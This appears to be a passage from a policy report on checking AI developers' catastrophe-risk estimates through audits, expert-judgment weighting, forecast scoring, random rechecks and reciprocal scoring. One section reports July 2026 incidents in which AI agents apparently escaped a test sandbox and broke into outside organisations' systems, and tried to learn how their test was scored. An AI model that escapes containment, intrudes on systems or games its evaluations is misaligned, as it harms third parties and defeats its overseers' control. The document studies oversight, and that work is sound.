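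An embedded evaluator can make that check, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat remeasured chimney smoke. But the evaluator has no similar way to check the probability that a working filter will fail against a determined attacker, or that a failure will end in catastrophe. Charnock and colleagues don't claim that evaluators can check these probabilities. Their recommendations concern how companies monitor and restrict their own AI agents and test whether their models have dangerous tendencies.

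### The intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

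Anthropic's earlier "very low" ratings were about catastrophes, and none of the intrusions was one, so these events do not prove the ratings wrong. An intrusion without catastrophic results is compatible with a yearly catastrophe risk of either 0.01% or 1%.

The earlier reports also only partly covered this kind of event. In February, Anthropic defined sabotage as a model's misuse of its access within an organisation to tamper with "that organization's systems or decision-making". Read strictly, that definition excludes a break-in at another company during a test. Anthropic did consider some related dangers, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control or sabotaging research at another AI developer, but its analysis centred on Opus 4.6 and did not assess OpenAI's agents. The breaches Anthropic disclosed in July involved later models.

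The April update on Mythos Preview noted that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. This resembles the behaviour of the agents at Hugging Face, which METR's August investigation found seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. Those agents were OpenAI's, so the resemblance is only in the type of behaviour.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered both companies, along with Google and Meta. It assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" by AI agents used inside the companies, a term that fits the July events better than Anthropic's definition of sabotage. But the assessment ended on 16 March, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it could not cover later systems.

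The intrusions can still change a sensible person's estimate. Suppose someone thinks a yearly catastrophe risk of 1% and one of 0.01% are equally likely to be correct. She also thinks that intrusions like these would happen in a given year with probability 60% if the higher figure is right and 20% if the lower one is. After an intrusion, she should consider the higher figure three times as likely as the lower one, which raises her average estimate from about 0.5% to 0.75%. Ten years without a catastrophe would change her estimate much less. If she had thought intrusions equally likely under both figures, her estimate would have stayed the same.

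The size of the change depends on the 60% and the 20%, and people can easily choose such figures after the event to suit their views. METR had raised a similar problem in March, when it complained that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour or what kinds would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. METR also wanted more predictions that tests could prove wrong. Without them, a critic can call the intrusions a refutation while a developer calls them a minor setback, and the earlier reports provide no way to settle the disagreement.

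The intrusions were stronger evidence about the companies' safeguards than about the catastrophe ratings, because a single escape by an agent disproves a claim that a test environment is sealed off. They also made the models' track records less reassuring. In March, METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had used it for weeks without major incidents, but by August nobody could have said the same about either company's newest models.

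Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as evidence when it raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk report, but had not done so when the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

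## Combining process audits with the parts of an estimate that can be checked

Auditors can check the measurements in a catastrophe estimate, but a regulator needs other ways to keep the untested judgments accurate and honest.

### Splitting an estimate into factors

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method used in the Reactor Safety Study to AI systems. An assessor starts with a feature of the system, such as expertise in biology or internet access, and works out step by step how it could lead to harm. The assessor then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and records the evidence and assumptions at each step.

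Engineers can calculate some of a power station's risk from the failure rates of its components. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can break an AI model down into parts like this, and that it may fail in ways its designers never expected. Where there are few past cases, they ask for a rough range, such as an order of magnitude, instead of a precise probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that its approach can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. It favours scenarios that can be divided into measurable steps, and experts supply the probabilities where there are no data.

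Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people will cause a disaster with its model's help. It expects 20 serious attempts a year. It estimates that each attempt would have a 2% chance of succeeding if the model helped without restriction, and that the safeguards have a 5% chance of failing to block that help. The expected number of disasters is then 20 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

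An auditor then hires testers, who get past the safeguards in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. This raises the estimate to 0.06 events a year, or about one every 17 years. The auditor has found a serious error, and a regulator with a limit of 0.05 would have to refuse the release.

The auditor has no similar test for the 2%, because nobody can give real attackers an unrestricted model and count the disasters. Suppose informed estimates of this factor range from 0.2% to 20%.

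| Chance of success with unrestricted help | Expected events a year if safeguards fail 5% of the time | Expected events a year if safeguards fail 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The audit tripled every figure, but the highest is still a hundred times the lowest. Further testing of the safeguards would barely narrow that range. With 30 failures in 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 11% to 21%. If we treat 0.2% to 20% as a 95% range too, and assume the errors in the two factors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the range for the total spans a factor of about 105. Unlimited testing would reduce this to 100.

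The developer could also cancel out the correction by lowering the 2% to 0.67%, which would bring its total back to 0.02. An auditor who had accepted 2% would find it hard to reject 0.67%, since both are well within the range that informed people consider plausible. To prevent this, a regulator could make developers commit to their judgments before they see the test results.

Reporting the total only as an order of magnitude would hide the correction, because 0.02 and 0.06 both lie between 0.01 and 0.1. A developer could avoid this by publishing exact figures for the factors it has measured and bands for the others.

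### Dependence between factors and missing scenarios

The calculation above treats its factors as independent, as developer B's did. Suppose two of the 20 attempts come from skilled groups and the other 18 from people with little skill.

| | Attempts a year | Success with unrestricted help | Safeguards fail | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled groups | 2 | 20% | 32% | 0.128 |
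| Others | 18 | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| Calculation from the averages | 20 | 2% | 5% | 0.02 |

The developer's averages of 2% and 5% are both correct, so an auditor who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong. But the real expected number of events is more than six times the developer's estimate.

Analysts can include this kind of dependence in a model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a proposal to use Markov chains, in which the result of one stage affects the probabilities at the next, and copulas, which are formulas that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. An auditor can then see what dependence the analysts assumed. But someone still has to estimate how strong it is, and there may be no data on how well skilled attackers do.

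The example also covers only misuse, leaving out theft of the model and an AI system acting on its own. If one missing scenario added 0.05 events a year, the audited total would rise from 0.06 to 0.11. To look for such gaps, Wisakanto and colleagues have the assessor imagine each feature of a system in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and prefer rough answers about many dangers to precise answers about a few. They also recommend a generous margin for dangers that nobody has thought of. An auditor can check that the developer added a margin, but not that it is large enough.

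### Scoring analysts on questions with known answers

The 2% has to come from expert judgment, though measurements can inform it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a method in which interviewers show cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model can solve. They then ask how likely an attacker using that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. An auditor can check that the model solves the tasks, but still needs a reason to trust one expert's answer over another's.

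Roger Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, bases trust in experts on their answers to "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The experts answer these along with the questions of interest, which come from the same field. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time.

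Each expert receives two scores. The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate will miss at least three of ten answers about 7% of the time, but seven or more only about nine times in a million. The second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well by always giving very wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores to set each expert's weight, and usually give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold.

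These weights can greatly affect a risk estimate. Suppose three analysts put the chance of success with unrestricted help at 0.5%, 2% and 10%. With the audited failure rate of 15%, equal weights give 0.125 expected events a year. If the weights based on the seed questions are 60% for the lowest estimate and 40% for the middle one, the figure falls to 0.033. If they are 40% for the middle estimate and 60% for the highest, it rises to 0.204.

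Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed a test of statistical accuracy on the seed questions at the 5% level. To see whether the weights worked on new questions, the researchers set them using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panels had better combined scores than equally weighted panels in 42 of the 49 studies.

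That advantage came from narrower ranges. The weighted panels' average statistical accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. A perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. Narrower ranges may be worth this loss of accuracy when estimating salmonella, but the loss is more worrying for catastrophes, where a range that is too narrow could lead a regulator to rule out the dangerous values.

Some people seem to be consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, rather than just lucky with the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this in 49 studies by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average statistical accuracy beat that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if only luck separated the experts.

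Earlier tests gave mixed results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes an analysis in which weighting by performance did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. Two other researchers found a significant advantage in one analysis but none in a later one with more studies. Colson and Cooke argue that those analyses were biased against the method because they removed one seed question at a time. Removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the panel then has to predict that same answer. The objection is sound, though Cooke has an interest in the success of his own method.

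All of these tests, including the shuffling, used only seed questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions of interest, which is why they needed expert judgment. A useful seed question for the 2% estimate might be how many of 50 volunteers completed a harmless laboratory task with an older model's help. Skill at such questions is relevant to the estimate, but it may not carry over to judging a real attack by a determined group.

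Cooke's method therefore helps a regulator decide which analysts' judgments deserve more weight, something a process audit does poorly. The method does little to deter shading, because an analyst can answer the seed questions honestly and then give a low answer on the risk estimate, which nobody will check. A developer could also test many analysts and keep only the high scorers who happened to give low estimates. A regulator could make this harder by writing the seed questions itself and fixing the panel before anyone gives an estimate. These steps would add work to a method that Hanea and Nane already call fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

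These studies also suggest a simpler step, which is asking experts for ranges instead of single best guesses. The true figure for the beef samples was 200, but the average of the 48 experts' middle estimates was 533. When the researchers combined the experts' full ranges instead, the middle of the result was close to 200, even with every expert weighted equally.

### Scoring short-range forecasts

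Seed questions usually test analysts once, but a developer's analysts could also make regular forecasts about their own work. Before each round of testing, they could predict how often the safeguards will fail. They could also predict how many security incidents the company will have in the next six months, or how well its next model will do on a test of dangerous abilities. A regulator could score these forecasts and audit the reasoning behind them. In the ten-month tournament, forecasters judged half on process and half on accuracy were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone.

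Regular forecasts can reveal whether analysts consistently underestimate risk. If they honestly report their median estimates, the result should be worse than predicted about half the time. The chance of this happening in at least nine of ten independent forecasts would be only about 1%. A regulator could spot this pattern without seeing internal drafts.

However, short-range accuracy may not show whose long-range estimates to trust. The best evidence on this comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and the answers to 38 short-range ones are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

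The accuracy scores measured some skill, since a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the more accurate participants did not consistently give either high or low estimates of long-term risk. A regulator who trusted only the most accurate forecasters would still have faced much the same disagreement.

Short-range skill may still be useful for long-range questions, but researchers could test that only by comparing long-range estimates with the outcomes. A small correlation could also have gone unnoticed, because even with answers from all 169 people, only a correlation of about 0.15 or more would have been statistically significant. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including some about the effects of AI, but the questions about extinction by 2100 will remain open.

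The choice of questions can also change who looks credible. Superforecasters and experts had almost the same overall accuracy, but both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. On four questions about AI tests, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. For example, the superforecasters gave a probability of only 2.3% to AI systems achieving the gold-medal performance they reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Since the experts also tended to give higher estimates of extinction risk from AI, someone worried about that risk could cite the AI questions, while a sceptic could cite the overall scores. Four related surprises are weak evidence either way, and forecasting rapid progress is a different task from forecasting a catastrophe.

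Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. A developer could likewise build an accurate record by forecasting every month that its headquarters will not burn down. A regulator should compare the developer's forecasts with such simple rules and give credit only for beating them.

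Scoring short-range forecasts gives analysts feedback and a reason to be careful, so it may make them more accurate. It can also deter them from distorting figures that somebody will soon check. But a developer could forecast its test results honestly to build trust, then use that trust to support a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe. German banks had a similar opportunity when supervisors examined their models.

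A developer that runs its own tests can also influence the results it has forecast. If it predicted a 5% failure rate, it could hire weaker testers or stop testing once the observed rate was close to 5%. It could leave a break-in out of its incident count by classifying it as a "configuration error." The regulator would therefore need to define an incident before the forecasting period began and have outsiders run the tests.

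### Random rechecks and penalties for false statements

Random rechecks were one of several changes that together led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more truthfully. A regulator could similarly pick some of the inputs in a risk report at random and have an outside team check them.

Suppose the developer reports a 5% failure rate for its safeguards, and the outside team makes 100 new attempts to get past them. The regulator investigates if ten or more succeed. A developer whose report was accurate would face an investigation about 3% of the time. That chance would rise to about 16% if the true failure rate were 7%, and to about 94% if it were 15%. Rechecks like this would catch large understatements but miss most small ones.

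The penalty must also be large enough to deter lying. If a false figure is worth $50 million to the developer and the regulator rechecks one input in five, the chance of catching it is about 0.2 × 0.94, or 19%. The fine would then have to exceed about $265 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If the regulator rechecked every input, a fine of about $53 million would be enough.

A high failure rate in the recheck does not prove that the developer lied, because attackers may have found a new method since the original tests or the outside team may have been more skilled. The regulator should therefore punish false records, such as records of tests that never took place or records that leave out results, but not honest measurements that turn out to be too low. It could also punish false claims of fact, such as a claim that a filter was running for all users.

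A recheck is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testing can establish only a lower limit on what a system can do, because testers who fail may not have tried hard enough or in the right way. If the outside team also got through only 5% of the time, a real attacker might still know a method that works every time. Developers could make this worse by training their filters to block the attacks that testers usually try.

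Rechecks protect against shading more directly than the other supplements considered so far, but only for claims that somebody can check. A developer that expects rechecks has a reason to move its optimism into factors that nobody can check, for example by lowering the 2% to 0.67%. It could also replace precise claims with vague ones, because a recheck can't disprove a statement that the safeguards are "robust".

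A regulator could make some of those judgments checkable by requiring the developer to collect each analyst's estimate separately and report them all. If the analysts' median was 2% and the developer reported 0.2%, the developer would be making a false statement about its own records. The developer could still pressure analysts to write down low figures or hire people who were already optimistic. An auditor would have to interview the analysts to find out about the pressure, and hiring optimists involves no false statement.

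### Predicting another group's forecast

Even with these supplements, analysts would never learn whether the 2% was right. But reciprocal scoring gives them quick feedback by rewarding them for predicting another group's median forecast. If they expect the other group to work hard and be accurate, their best strategy is to work out the right answer themselves.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, show how rewarding forecasters for agreeing could go wrong, using a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Three forecasters can each answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three agree, so they could win by all answering zero. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, the others can win only by doing it too. This solution assumes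 that careful people will reach the same answer, which seems unlikely for many questions about AI.

The researchers tested the method on ordinary questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. On the main measure, the panel-matching group was about as accurate as the accuracy group, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the full range each participant gave, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can improve accuracy, at least on questions where a well-informed panel is likely to be roughly right.

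A second study shows that forecasters who agree closely on one question can still be wrong about a related one. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams worked separately, and forecasters earned more for predicting the other team's median. The two teams ranked the policies very similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate of total COVID-19 deaths that year was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. The official count was near their 75th percentile, within the range they considered plausible.

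A catastrophe estimate can't be checked against an official count, so an error shared by both groups could go unnoticed. Suppose both groups take a figure of 0.2% from the same influential paper, and the true chance of success with unrestricted help is 2%. Each group would predict the other's answer exactly and get a perfect score for an estimate ten times too low. A developer could encourage this by choosing both groups from people who already share its views, or by giving both the same optimistic briefing. The groups could also secretly agree on their answers, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping them anonymous and using more than two.

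Reciprocal scoring may make honest analysts work harder, but it can't show whether a group's shared view is correct. A regulator could reduce the danger of a shared error by recruiting the groups from different professions. But if the groups disagreed as widely as the experts and superforecasters in the existential-risk tournament, they might predict each other's answers well, and the regulator would still have to decide which group to believe.
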